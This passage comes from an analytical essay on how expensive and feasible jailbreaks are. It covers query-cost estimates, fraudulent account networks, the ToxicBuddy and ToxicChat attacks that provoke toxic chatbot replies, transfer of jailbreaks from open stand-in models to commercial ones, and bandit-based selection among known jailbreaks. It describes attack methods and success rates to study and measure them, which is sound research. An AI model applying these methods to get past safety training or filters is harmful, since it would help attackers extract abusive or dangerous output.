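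An average is also a strange price for someone who needs only one jailbreak, and some of the 63 may be near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues therefore calculate a second figure, for an imagined attacker who works through the combinations in random order. The attacker tries each one on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than 4. They test each survivor on 103 requests and stop at the first that proves reliable. The expected cost is

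c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × R

where

- c is the average API price of one attempt
- s is the average chance that a combination passes the first test
- V is the number of combinations in the pool
- W is the number of them that one would expect to pass both tests
- R is a correction for near-copies, equal to 1 if the successful combinations are all different and larger if they overlap.

The sample size of 103 comes from a standard calculation. It is the smallest sample with which a test will usually accept an attack whose true success rate is 85%, while accepting one whose true rate is 75% at most 5% of the time.

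Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of combinations pass the first test, 1% pass both, and none are near-copies. The attacker makes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per combination and tries 100 combinations on average, or 1,275 attempts in total. At ten cents each, that is about $128. Without the quick first test, it would take 10,300 attempts and $1,030. Most of the expense comes from checking that an attack is reliable. Someone who wants one toxic sentence can skip that check, which is another reason the dollar figures do not apply to toxic speech.

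For the imagined attacker, the cost was between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where random search found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a simple average of $24 for Grok in the cyber domain, where the calculation for the imagined attacker gives $206. The two methods differ by a factor of more than eight on the same tests, so the ranking of the models is more trustworthy than any one price. The ranking also stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings of their calculation.

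Where the search found no jailbreak, they give a lower bound on the cost of about $14,200. The bound relies on a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If a pool of combinations should contain three successes on average, the chance of finding none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A search that finds nothing therefore gives 95% confidence that the expected number is below three, and the cost is calculated from that. The bound applies to someone who searches in the same way. A cleverer attacker might pay less, and spending more to search the pool won't help if it contains no such jailbreak.

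Other features of the tests probably make jailbreaks look more expensive than they are. The automated judge missed 23.6% of the successes that people recognised, but wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The tests also used only static attacks, which the attacker fixes before the first query, and left out adaptive attacks, which change in response to the victim's replies. When one experienced tester chose 500 combinations by hand, the number of universal jailbreaks rose to 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

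On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the accounts an attacker would lose. Every attempt included a request for help with a weapon or a cyberattack, which filters are built to detect. If the filters flagged a tenth of the 1,275 attempts in the example and each account lasted for ten flags, the attacker would lose about 13 accounts. FAR.AI warns that its figures assume use of its own toolkit and are not a market price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still listed the July results in November 2026, although OpenAI and Google had released newer models by then.

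### Attackers with thousands of accounts

Queries are scarce only if accounts are hard to replace, and for some organisations accounts do not seem hard to replace. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

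In September 2026, Anthropic further accused Moonshot of using 5,380 fraudulent accounts to get round the ban on using Claude from China, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. It said Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days. That is about 56 per account, few enough for each account to resemble an ordinary customer's. Anthropic put Moonshot's total between May and July at more than 23 million exchanges.

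Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told CNBC that some organisations create tens or even hundreds of thousands of fake accounts, according to Adevărul's *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*. He said the problem is very hard to stop completely but worth slowing down. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax did not respond to CNBC's requests for comment. All of these figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

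If these figures are even roughly right, a network of this size would succeed many times even under a strict policy of banning each account at its first flag. With 24,000 accounts, a success rate of 3.27% and a flag on half of all queries, an attacker would expect nearly 1,500 successes. This estimate assumes that the provider bans accounts one at a time. In practice, providers also look for groups of accounts that behave alike, and finding one group could let them ban thousands of accounts at once.

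Distillation is also much easier to hide than an attack on a chatbot's safety, because each question can be ordinary and only the volume is suspicious. The accounts in Anthropic's first report averaged about 670 exchanges. If just 1% of messages drew a flag and the first flag ended the account, accounts would last 100 messages on average. So these networks show how many innocent-looking questions a determined organisation can send, but they are weaker evidence that anyone can send millions of messages that filters recognise as harmful.

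People with less money can buy a share of such access. *How fraudulent AWS accounts feed a Claude distillation market* (Dekker, 2026) describes a seller on Telegram who offered access to Claude at six cents on the dollar. At that rate, a $58 token bill would be about $3.50. When a provider bans one of the accounts behind the service, the seller bears the loss first, and presumably won't tolerate customers whose messages keep causing bans.

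The assumption that queries are scarce therefore holds best for people with one or two accounts in their own name and for independent researchers who will not open false ones. It does not hold for companies or states willing to run networks of fraudulent accounts, or for government testers whose accounts are exempt from bans. Buyers of resold access fall in between.

Most people who want toxic speech from a chatbot probably belong in the first group. A rival laboratory can save much of its development costs by copying a model, enough to pay for many fake accounts. A hateful sentence has no comparable value, and none of these reports describes anyone using a network of fake accounts to obtain one.

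## Preparing the attack on another model

An attacker with one account can still run a long search by doing most of it on their own model. They send the target chatbot only the finished messages, so the attack depends on transfer, meaning that messages developed on one model also work on another. For toxic speech, the clearest worked example is ToxicBuddy, an attack that Si and colleagues built in 2022 against chatbots much simpler than current assistants.

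### How ToxicBuddy works

The attack starts from the million posts from 4chan's politics board that Si and colleagues had run through BlenderBot-small and TwitterBot. They kept every post that scored as non-toxic but drew a toxic reply. That left at most about 52,000 posts for BlenderBot-small and 27,000 (2.68%) for TwitterBot. Reddit posts had drawn toxic replies less often, so the researchers left them out.

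They then fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each collection. GPT-2 is a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019, and fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller body of text until its output resembles that text. The version they used has only 124 million weights. Such a model gives a sentence of T tokens a probability by multiplying the probability of each token given the ones before it:

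P(w₁, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Fine-tuning raises this product for the collected posts, which makes GPT-2 more likely to generate similar sentences. The training data contains neither the chatbots' replies nor the posts that failed. GPT-2 therefore imitates everything the successful posts have in common, including the board's general style, whether or not that style contributed to their success.

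Finally, the researchers had each fine-tuned model write 3,000 new queries. In one set, 4.6% of the queries were themselves toxic, and in the other, 7.7% were. An attacker could score the queries and discard the toxic ones before sending any.

The two settings differ only in where the million forum posts go.

| Step | Closed world | Open world |
|---|---|---|
| Send the forum posts and collect replies | Victim | Stand-in |
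| Score the pairs and keep the useful posts | No contact with the victim | No contact with the victim |
| Fine-tune GPT-2 and generate queries | No contact with the victim | No contact with the victim |
| Send the generated queries | Victim | Victim |

In the open world, the attacker sends the victim no queries until the last step. The researchers sent all 3,000 queries to measure how often the attack succeeds, but an attacker who wants one toxic reply can stop at the first success.

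### Success at home and away

In the closed-world tests, the non-toxic-to-toxic rate was 2.70% on BlenderBot-small and 23.47% on TwitterBot. The rate for generated queries was nearly nine times the rate for raw forum posts on TwitterBot, but only about half on BlenderBot-small. Si and colleagues attribute the BlenderBot-small result to that chatbot being very sensitive to small changes in wording.

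A closed-world attacker hardly needs the generator. These chatbots chose their replies by beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial replies at each step and returns the best complete one. This involves no randomness, so the same message sent on its own should get the same reply. The attacker could therefore resend a post that had already worked. New queries become useful when the operator has blocked the old ones or when the victim is a different chatbot.

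For the open-world tests, the researchers compared the queries from the TwitterBot version with three sets of messages written by people: messages meant to lure a chatbot into an unsafe reply, plainly offensive messages, and polite conversation.

| Queries | BlenderBot-medium | BlenderBot-large | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicBuddy, basic | 3.27% | 6.67% | 8.27% |
| ToxicBuddy, better of two refinements | 4.03% | 10.57% | 10.70% |
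| Written by people to lure a chatbot | 2.01% | 3.50% | 1.69% |
| Offensive messages | 0.67% | 1.00% | 0.67% |
| Polite conversation | 0.71% | 0.71% | 0.00% |

The basic attack was between a seventh and a third as successful as it had been on TwitterBot. It still beat the human-written adversarial messages on all three victims, but the non-toxic-to-toxic rate favours it because toxic replies to toxic messages don't count as successes. Many of the human-written messages are probably toxic by this measure, since their average toxicity score is 0.423, close to the cutoff of 0.5.

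The dialogue safety classifier gives a fairer comparison because it counts every unsafe reply, whatever the query. By this measure, ToxicBuddy's basic attack draws unsafe replies more often than human-written queries do: 2.90% against 1.69% on BlenderBot-medium, 5.80% against 3.07% on BlenderBot-large and 3.70% against 1.27% on DialoGPT. ToxicBuddy's lead is therefore probably real, though on DialoGPT its rate is about three times the human-written rate by this measure, down from about five times.

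Si and colleagues also tried 3,000 non-toxic sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts. These drew toxic replies 0.03% to 0.23% of the time, so harmless text in general rarely works, and the choice of queries matters a great deal.

However, they did not send the kept forum posts themselves to the three new victims, so it is unclear how much the fine-tuned GPT-2 contributed. An attacker might have done just as well without any training, by replaying posts that had worked on TwitterBot.

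### More success, less variety

The two refinements narrow the range of queries that GPT-2 produces. In the first, the researchers made GPT-2 begin each query with one of the 30 most common three-word openings among the successful posts. This raised the closed-world rate on TwitterBot from 23.47% to 32.60%. Two-word openings lowered the rate to 19.57%.

For the second refinement, they grouped the collected posts by meaning into 100 clusters and fine-tuned GPT-2 only on the 25 whose posts had drawn the most toxic replies on average. The rate on TwitterBot rose to 37.67%, compared with 31.70% when they instead used the 25 clusters with the least toxic posts.

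The gains came with more repetition. Si and colleagues measured the repetition with Self-BLEU, which compares each sentence with the others in its set and is higher when they share more word sequences. For two-word sequences, the score was 0.413 for the basic queries, 0.515 for the best clusters and 0.615 for the three-word openings.

The refinements also tended to help less on models other than TwitterBot. Training on the best clusters multiplied the success rate by 1.6 on TwitterBot but by only about 1.2 on BlenderBot-medium and 1.3 on DialoGPT, though it kept its full effect on BlenderBot-large. On BlenderBot-medium, the gain was about 23 extra successes in 3,000 queries, which could be due to chance. The refinements presumably exploit some weaknesses specific to TwitterBot.

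An attacker with few queries needs variety because near-copies tend to succeed or fail together, although the researchers think variety matters more to someone studying a chatbot's failures and success matters more to an attacker. With 20 independent queries to BlenderBot-large, the basic attack's success rate of 6.67% per query gives a 75% chance of at least one success, and the refined attack's rate of 10.57% gives 89%. But if the refined queries come in pairs of near-copies with the same outcome, they amount to only 10 attempts, and the chance falls to 67%, lower than with the basic attack. Repetitive queries are also easier for an operator to recognise as coming from one source.

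### Triggers that need the model's weights

Earlier in 2022, Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues attacked DialoGPT differently in *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*. They started from a 2019 method that searches for a trigger, a short sequence of words that makes a model more likely to produce toxic text. The search uses the model's probabilities and gradients, so the attacker needs its weights.

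Triggers found this way are usually gibberish, so a defender can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Ordinary DialoGPT conversation had a perplexity of about 39, while triggers from the older method had a perplexity of around ten million. Mehrabi and colleagues also required triggers to be fluent and relevant, which lowered their perplexity to about 160.

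Researchers tested the attack in 100 conversations between two copies of DialoGPT, with the attack in the third turn. Human raters judged about 20% of the replies toxic. The attack was most effective when the researchers picked the most toxic of the candidate messages and least effective when they picked the least toxic, so it suits an attacker who is willing to send toxic messages.

Si and colleagues later compared the two approaches. The trigger attack had a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 0% on BlenderBot-medium and 2.00% on DialoGPT, compared with 3.27% and 8.27% for ToxicBuddy. They could not run the trigger attack on BlenderBot-large because their graphics cards had too little memory. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they used an intermediate version of the trigger attack, reduced it to a single turn and did not count toxic replies to toxic messages. It still shows that these triggers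 are poor at getting toxic replies to harmless-looking messages, even for someone who has the weights.

To attack a closed chatbot, the attacker would have to compute triggers on a stand-in model and rely on transfer. Mehrabi and colleagues tested transfer between toxicity classifiers rather than between chatbots. They attacked DialoGPT throughout, choosing messages with one classifier and checking whether two others also rated the replies toxic.

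### Why a message works on more than one model

The chatbots of 2022 were trained on online conversations, many from the same sites. The successful forum posts were mostly about race, gender and politics, and many were questions. The attack may have transferred between chatbots because people online often answer such questions with abuse, and all these chatbots had learned to imitate those answers. Si and colleagues give a similar reason why DialoGPT was more vulnerable than BlenderBot-medium, which was fine-tuned on much safer data.

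They also conclude that larger chatbots tend to be more vulnerable, because BlenderBot-large gave toxic replies more often than BlenderBot-medium. However, the medium version is a distilled copy of the large one, so the two differ in training as well as size.

This explanation does not cover models that have learned to refuse, where the attacker needs a message that defeats the refusal training of two separate models. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, looked for what such models share. They combined 33 known jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests and tested the resulting 10,329 messages on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion weights. They collected ten replies to each message, and a judge model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how harmful and useful it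 was.

They summarise the ten scores in two ways. The strength of a jailbreak on the stand-in is the mean score:

strength = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) / 10

A message's success on the victim is the highest of its ten scores, and a score of at least 0.5 counts as a successful jailbreak. A message that works in only one of ten replies can therefore be successful but weak. This measure suits an attacker who can test a message many times on the stand-in and needs it to work only once on the victim, although ten tries per message would quickly use up a small query budget.

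The researchers also compared the models' internal representations, the lists of numbers that a model produces as it processes a text. They gave every model the same 10,000 harmless instructions and, for each instruction, found its 100 neighbours, the other instructions that the model represented most similarly. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour relations they share divided by the number that occur in either model. If two models' lists of 100 neighbours for an instruction had 50 in common, the result for that instruction would be 50/150, or 0.33.

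The strength of a jailbreak on one model was always a good predictor of its success on another when the two models were very similar, but only sometimes when they were dissimilar. The relationship was tighter for models with at least 14 billion weights. Because the instructions were harmless, the measure does not depend directly on how the models refuse.

Similar models often have similar training data, which could explain the correlation by itself. Angell and colleagues therefore changed the similarity directly in three pairs of open models. They trained a stand-in on the victim's replies to harmless instructions, and jailbreaks then transferred better. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. This is better evidence that similarity causes transfer, but the training required replies to 52,000 instructions. Harmless queries may raise few flags, but 52,000 is too many for an attack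 meant to use few queries.

From these results, the researchers argue that jailbreaks exploit a deeper flaw in how models represent text, as well as gaps in their safety training. Three pairs of open models are limited evidence for such a broad claim. It seems safe to conclude more narrowly that a stand-in is more useful the more closely it resembles the victim. An outsider usually can't measure that resemblance because the victim's internal representations are hidden.

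### What limits transfer

How well attacks transfer between two models depends on the direction, even though the models' similarity does not. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues took attacks found on each of four open models and replayed them on the other three. The table shows how often the reply to a harmful request scored at least 4 out of 5.

| Prepared on | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20B | Llama 3.1-70B | gpt-oss-120B |
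|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 16% | 64% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | – | 70% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 92% | 8% | – | 6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 72% | 46% | – |

Much of the variation in transfer rates comes from the victim's own resistance. Almost any attack worked on Qwen3-8B, which complied with about a third of the harmful requests even without an attack, but very few worked on gpt-oss-120B, which refused all the requests when asked directly. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect a weak victim more than a good stand-in.

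Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues recommend larger open models as stand-ins, since attacks found on models that were harder to attack tended to work on easier ones. Using a stand-in from the target's model family also seems to help. Attacks from gpt-oss-120B worked on the smaller model in its family 72% of the time, while those from the two unrelated models worked 8% and 16% of the time. However, gpt-oss-120B was the worst of the three stand-ins for attacking Llama 3.1-70B.

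Even models from the same company can differ a great deal in how well they resist an attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to carry out prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. The attacking model was trained against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra until it succeeded 45.0% of the time within ten attempts. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most robust model in the same family, it succeeded 7.3% of the time within ten attempts and 2.9% with one. The researchers had not trained it on Sol because they could not afford the queries, and an outsider is in much the same position. Prompt injection is a different harm from toxic speech, but the drop shows how specialised an attack can become.

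A company can also change an open model before deploying it. In *Snare* (2026), adding a small set of weights made attacks computed on the original model largely ineffective on the modified one. An attacker who correctly guesses which open model a chatbot uses may therefore still prepare the attack on the wrong weights.

An attack may also transfer poorly if the stand-in is much smaller than the victim. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes attack images prepared on a model with 7 billion weights. On GPT-5, the success rate was 26% with the attack and 24% without it. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it was 20% with the attack and 30% without it, so the image seems to have made refusal more likely. The researchers attribute these results to the difference in size between the stand-in and the victims, but they lacked the computing power to test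 a larger stand-in.

### Replays on closed models in 2025 and 2026

Several research groups have prepared jailbreaks on open models and tried them on commercial ones. In *Atoxia*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write attack messages, rewarding it according to the probability that an open model would respond with a chosen harmful answer. Because the reward depends on that probability, the training has to use a stand-in for the commercial model. Despite the attack's name, the main tests concern forbidden assistance, such as help with fraud, more than toxic speech.

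With Llama 2-7B as the stand-in, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 25.0% of requests in one attempt and 61.5% within ten, as judged by GPT-4o itself. A simpler keyword-based judge gave 41.4% and 66.3%. If every attempt had an independent 25% chance of success, ten attempts would have succeeded on 94% of requests. The actual rate was lower, which suggests that some requests are much harder than others.

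Success depended on the attack method as well as the choice of stand-in. An older attack called AdvPrompter, also trained on Llama 2-7B, succeeded against GPT-4o for only 3.8% of requests in one attempt and 14.4% within ten. When Du and colleagues trained their attack on the newer Llama 3-8B, its success rate in one attempt fell from 25.0% to 13.5%.

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues did the most direct test of newer models. They allowed up to 100 attempts for each of 50 harmful requests on gpt-oss-120B, or 5,000 attempts at most. They then took 40 attacks that had earned the highest grade and sent them unchanged to five commercial models. Each commercial model received 40 queries, and none of them came from the search.

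*JailBound* (2026), from November, reports a similar test with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B as the stand-in. *TAO-Attack* (2026) used Vicuna-7B, an older open model, as the stand-in. The table gives the main results for all four studies.

| Study | Stand-in | Victim | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Llama 2-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.9% in one attempt |
| | | GPT-4o mini | 13.5% in one attempt |
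| | | GPT-4o | 25.0% in one attempt |
| *TAO-Attack* | Vicuna-7B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-4o mini | 90.0% |
| | | GPT-5 | 70.0% |
| | | Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0% |
| | | Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.0% |
| *JailBound* | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.2% |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 29.5% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.8% |

The 82% success rate in *TAO-Attack* is less impressive than it looks, because it was measured on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already an old model. The same attack had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models.

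The figures from Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues call for more caution. They judged answers with gpt-oss-120B, the same model on which they had found the attacks, and its grades had guided the search. If it tends to overrate a certain kind of answer, the search will have favoured attacks that produce such answers, and the judge will overrate them again when a commercial model gives them. They leave human checks to future work. The sample is also only 40 attacks, so a measured rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 83%, and a measured rate of 17.5% with a true rate from about 7% to 33%.

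The two Claude models refused outright in 26 and 25 of the 40 cases, while the other three did so in at most four, a gap too large for chance. This agrees with the differences between companies that FAR.AI found. Gemini 3 Flash was as vulnerable as GPT-5, even though the attacks were found on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, so a common origin cannot explain Gemini's vulnerability. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues credit Anthropic's safety training for Claude's refusals, though a test through a public API cannot separate the effect of training from that of any filters around the model.

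No single number describes how vulnerable a model is to transfer, because studies use different attacks, requests and judges. Published results for GPT-5 vary widely, and include the 70% above and the image attack that added two points to the rate without an attack. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) reports 18.67% on GPT-5 for its strongest attack, 1.67% for a weaker version and 0% for every older attack it tested, although two of those older attacks had reached more than 40% on GPT-4.1. Together, the results show that some messages prepared entirely on an open model work on commercial ones, sometimes often, and that newer models resist many attacks that worked on their predecessors.

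### What the 2022 result says about current assistants

The recent transfer tests above all involve jailbreaks or prompt injection, but ToxicBuddy's queries usually don't ask for anything forbidden. A high jailbreak rate on GPT-5 is therefore no evidence that GPT-5 would insult someone who asks a pointed question about politics.

No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 test on assistants released in 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu tested seven open models from 2024 or earlier. They gave each model toxic and non-toxic prompts to continue and scored the output with Perspective. The table shows the results for two models, each in a base version, trained only to predict text, and an instruct version, trained further to follow instructions.

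| Model | Toxic output after non-toxic prompts | Toxic output after toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B, base | 20.33% | 98.75% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, instruct | 2.58% | 62.79% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 21.67% | 99.50% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 4.67% | 79.26% |

Zhang and colleagues call these percentages average toxicity scores, but several exceed the maximum scores they report for the same models, which is impossible for an average. The percentages are more likely the share of prompts that led to toxic output. If the researchers sampled several continuations per prompt and counted the prompt as a success when any of them was toxic, the rate for a single reply would be lower.

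Whatever the exact measure, the further training reduced toxic output after non-toxic prompts about eightfold in Llama and nearly fivefold in Mistral. This suggests that the weakness ToxicBuddy exploits is much smaller in models trained as assistants, but still present in small open ones. Continuing a sentence is also a different task from answering a question. Si and colleagues found that prompts designed for text continuation had much less effect on their chatbots.

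*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) provides similar evidence. Each of two language models was given 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a mix of neutral prompts and ones known to provoke toxic text, 100 times. One model, OLMo, gave toxic output 0.6% of the time, and most prompts never produced any from either model. At 0.6%, an attacker choosing prompts blindly would need about 167 queries on average to succeed. An attacker who had first found the few bad prompts on a copy of the model would need far fewer, which is the advantage ToxicBuddy's preparation aims for. Nobody seems to have tested whether those prompts would also work on a different assistant.

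Other recent work on toxicity does not answer this question. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) tests reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, but only with 1,200 toxic prompts. *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025) presents EvoTox, which repeatedly rewrites prompts to get more toxic replies. It runs this search on the model being tested, so its results reflect what an attacker could do with many queries to the victim.

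The 2022 rates of 3% to 11% should therefore not be applied to current assistants, because they come from chatbots that had learned to imitate online conversation, had little training in refusing and ran without filters in the main tests. The procedure can still be used, and free open models now make far better stand-ins than TwitterBot was. But preparing on a stand-in can only find weaknesses that the victim shares. If training has removed an assistant's tendency to answer harmless questions with abuse, collecting more forum posts will not restore it.

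## What a few queries to the victim add

A prepared message usually fails. Even the better open-world attacks of 2022 drew a toxic reply to only about one message in ten. An attacker with queries left can continue the same conversation, use the replies to choose a different message, or simply try again.

In a conversation, the victim's earlier replies become part of the input for its next one. An attacker searching for a message that works can also use the replies to judge which messages look promising. An attacker who simply repeats an attempt only needs to know whether it succeeded.

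### Continuing one conversation

A chatbot normally receives the conversation so far along with each new message. If Qₙ is the nth message and Rₙ the nth reply, the probability of a given reply is

P(Rₙ | Q₁, R₁, …, Qₙ₋₁, Rₙ₋₁, Qₙ)

A message that gets a harmless answer on its own may therefore get a different one after four others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Understanding Multi-Turn Toxic Behaviors in Open-Domain Chatbots*, using ToxicBuddy queries that had failed to draw toxic replies. In one example, DialoGPT's replies to five such questions scored at most 0.450 for toxicity when the questions were asked separately. When they were asked in a single conversation, the reply to the fifth scored 0.666, above the usual cutoff of 0.5. DialoGPT's replies were partly random in these tests, so one example can't show whether the conversation or chance caused the higher score.

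The researchers then built ToxicChat, a chatbot meant to get other chatbots to produce toxic replies. They fine-tuned a medium-sized version of DialoGPT on 1,000 artificial conversations, each made of ten online comments that people had rated for toxicity. In the most effective version, they arranged the comments in order of increasing toxicity. ToxicChat could learn from this how a conversation becomes more toxic, but it could not learn how to argue for anything because the comments had no logical connection with one another.

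ToxicChat starts with a prepared opening sentence, then generates the next four messages, taking the victim's replies into account. It does not score those replies or go back to an earlier point if the conversation is going badly. Each conversation takes five queries.

Chen and colleagues ran 100 conversations in each setting. They report the share of conversations with at least one toxic reply and the share in which a non-toxic message drew a toxic reply. The table compares ToxicChat with messages that people had written to provoke chatbots and with plainly offensive messages.

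| Victim | Messages | Any toxic reply | Toxic reply to a non-toxic message |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot-large | ToxicChat | 34% | 10% |
| | Written to provoke | 10% | 7% |
| | Offensive | 24% | 4% |
| BlenderBot-small | ToxicChat | 67% | 11% |
| | Written to provoke | 15% | 4% |
| | Offensive | 76% | 10% |
| DialoGPT-large | ToxicChat | 65% | 12% |
| | Written to provoke | 17% | 12% |
| | Offensive | 3% | 6% |

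The last row must contain an error, because every conversation in the right-hand column also belongs in the one beside it.

ToxicChat's high rates come mostly from conversations in which its own messages were toxic. Its messages had an average toxicity score between 0.46 and 0.49, so many must have been over the cutoff, and an input filter could flag those. Its lead is much smaller when only replies to non-toxic messages count, and on DialoGPT-large it disappears. With 100 conversations, a measured rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of about 6% to 17%, so some of the remaining differences could be due to chance.

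These rates are also per conversation, whereas Si and colleagues counted single query-reply pairs. ToxicBuddy's basic attack on BlenderBot-large had a non-toxic-to-toxic rate of 6.67% per query. Five independent queries would therefore have a 29% chance of at least one success, compared with ToxicChat's 10% for a conversation of the same length. The 29% is somewhat high because ToxicBuddy's queries resemble one another, and the two studies' conditions differed. Still, an attacker who wants to stay below the toxicity cutoff would probably have done better with five separate questions than with one conversation, while ToxicChat suits an attacker who doesn't mind sending toxic messages.

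Chen and colleagues began 500 conversations between ToxicChat and DialoGPT with sentences from Reddit and found 205 different openings that led to a toxic reply at some point. When they sent these sentences on their own, only 37 drew a toxic reply. The other 168, or 82%, would have passed a test that sends each sentence once.

This is good evidence that single-message tests miss failures that occur in conversation. It is weaker evidence that the openings themselves are dangerous, because ToxicChat generated the four messages that followed. The victim also has five chances to produce a toxic reply in a conversation, compared with one in the single-message test. Sending each opening five times in separate conversations would have been a fairer test.

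All the victims ran without filters in these tests and had little refusal training. A monitor that follows a whole conversation might also detect the rise in toxicity. More recent attacks, including those of Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues, also use several turns, but they are designed to elicit forbidden assistance, so they cannot show whether a current assistant would drift into abuse in the same way.

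### Choosing the next attempt from earlier replies

An attacker who starts a new conversation for each attempt can still learn from failed attempts by scoring each reply with their own toxicity classifier. If a reply scores 0.4, similar messages may be worth trying.

Bayesian red teaming, which Lee and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies this idea to testing language models. It builds on Bayesian optimisation, a general method for problems in which each trial is expensive. A statistical model uses the results so far to predict a score μ(x) for every untried message x, together with a measure of uncertainty σ(x). One common rule then tries the message with the highest value of

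μ(x) + κσ(x)

where κ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. Suppose that κ is 1. A message similar to one that nearly worked might have a predicted score of 0.35 and an uncertainty of 0.05, for a total of 0.40. A message unlike anything tried so far might have a predicted score of only 0.20 but an uncertainty of 0.30, for a total of 0.50. The rule picks the unfamiliar message because the attacker stands to learn more from it.

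The predictions are only useful if similar messages get similar replies. BlenderBot-small would have been hard to attack with such a search because it was very sensitive to small changes in wording. Refusals are also a problem. Identical refusals all get the same low toxicity score, so the model can't learn from them which message came closest to getting a toxic reply.

Later in 2023, Chao and colleagues' *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* used a second language model to read the victim's reply and revise the message. This model can use the wording of a refusal, which a numerical score leaves out. A successful jailbreak often took fewer than twenty queries, though a failed attack could use 60 or more on a single request.

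In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested a smaller version of this attack that used at most nine replies per request. As judged by a language model, it succeeded on 8% of requests for forbidden assistance on Llama 2-7B, 20% on Qwen3-8B and 34% on Vicuna-7B. Vicuna complied with 24% of the same requests when asked once without any attack. These results are weak evidence about the original attack, which allowed several times as many replies.

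### Choosing among known jailbreaks

People have published so many jailbreaks that an attacker may not need to write one, but it is hard to know which of them works on a particular victim. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) studied how a non-expert could find out with as few queries as possible.

The study treats the choice of jailbreak as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines. A player faces several machines with unknown chances of paying out. On each turn, the player chooses one and sees only whether it pays. Playing the machine that has done best so far brings in money now, while trying another may reveal a better one. In the study, the machines are 70 known jailbreaks, and a payout is a reply that a judge model classifies as harmful.

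Thompson sampling, one of the algorithms they tested, handles this trade-off by keeping a probability distribution for each option's success rate. In its usual form, it draws a random value from every distribution and chooses the option with the highest draw. An option with few trials has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces a high draw and is tried again. As results accumulate, the distributions narrow and the algorithm settles on the options that work.

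Shukla and colleagues measure what the attacker loses through imperfect knowledge as regret:

regret = success rate of the best single jailbreak − attacker's success rate

With a suitable algorithm, regret approaches zero as the number of turns grows, but an attacker with a few dozen queries never gets near that limit. In an invented example, one jailbreak works 70% of the time and the other 69 each work 20% of the time. Trying each once takes 70 queries, and about 14 of the weak ones succeed. Retrying all the successful ones brings the total to about 85 queries and still leaves about three weak ones. By then, there is a 51% chance that the best jailbreak has failed at least once and been eliminated.

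The study allowed its algorithms far more queries. They explored with 9,036 requests, one query each, before being tested on 1,239 others. Trying all 70 jailbreaks on every exploration request would have taken about 630,000 queries, but even 9,036 is too many for most outsiders.

The victims were 15 open models with between 270 million and 120 billion weights. Without a jailbreak, they gave harmful answers to 44% of the test requests on average. The best single jailbreak raised this to 73%. Thompson sampling raised it to 84.6% with one try per request, even when the exploration used different subjects from the test. When the attacker could try five jailbreaks per request, the average success rate rose as high as 97%.

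Learning from the victim's responses helped most on models where the usually successful jailbreaks failed. On gpt-oss-20B, the jailbreak with the best average across models succeeded only 6% of the time, but Thompson sampling succeeded 49% of the time because it found other jailbreaks that worked on that model.

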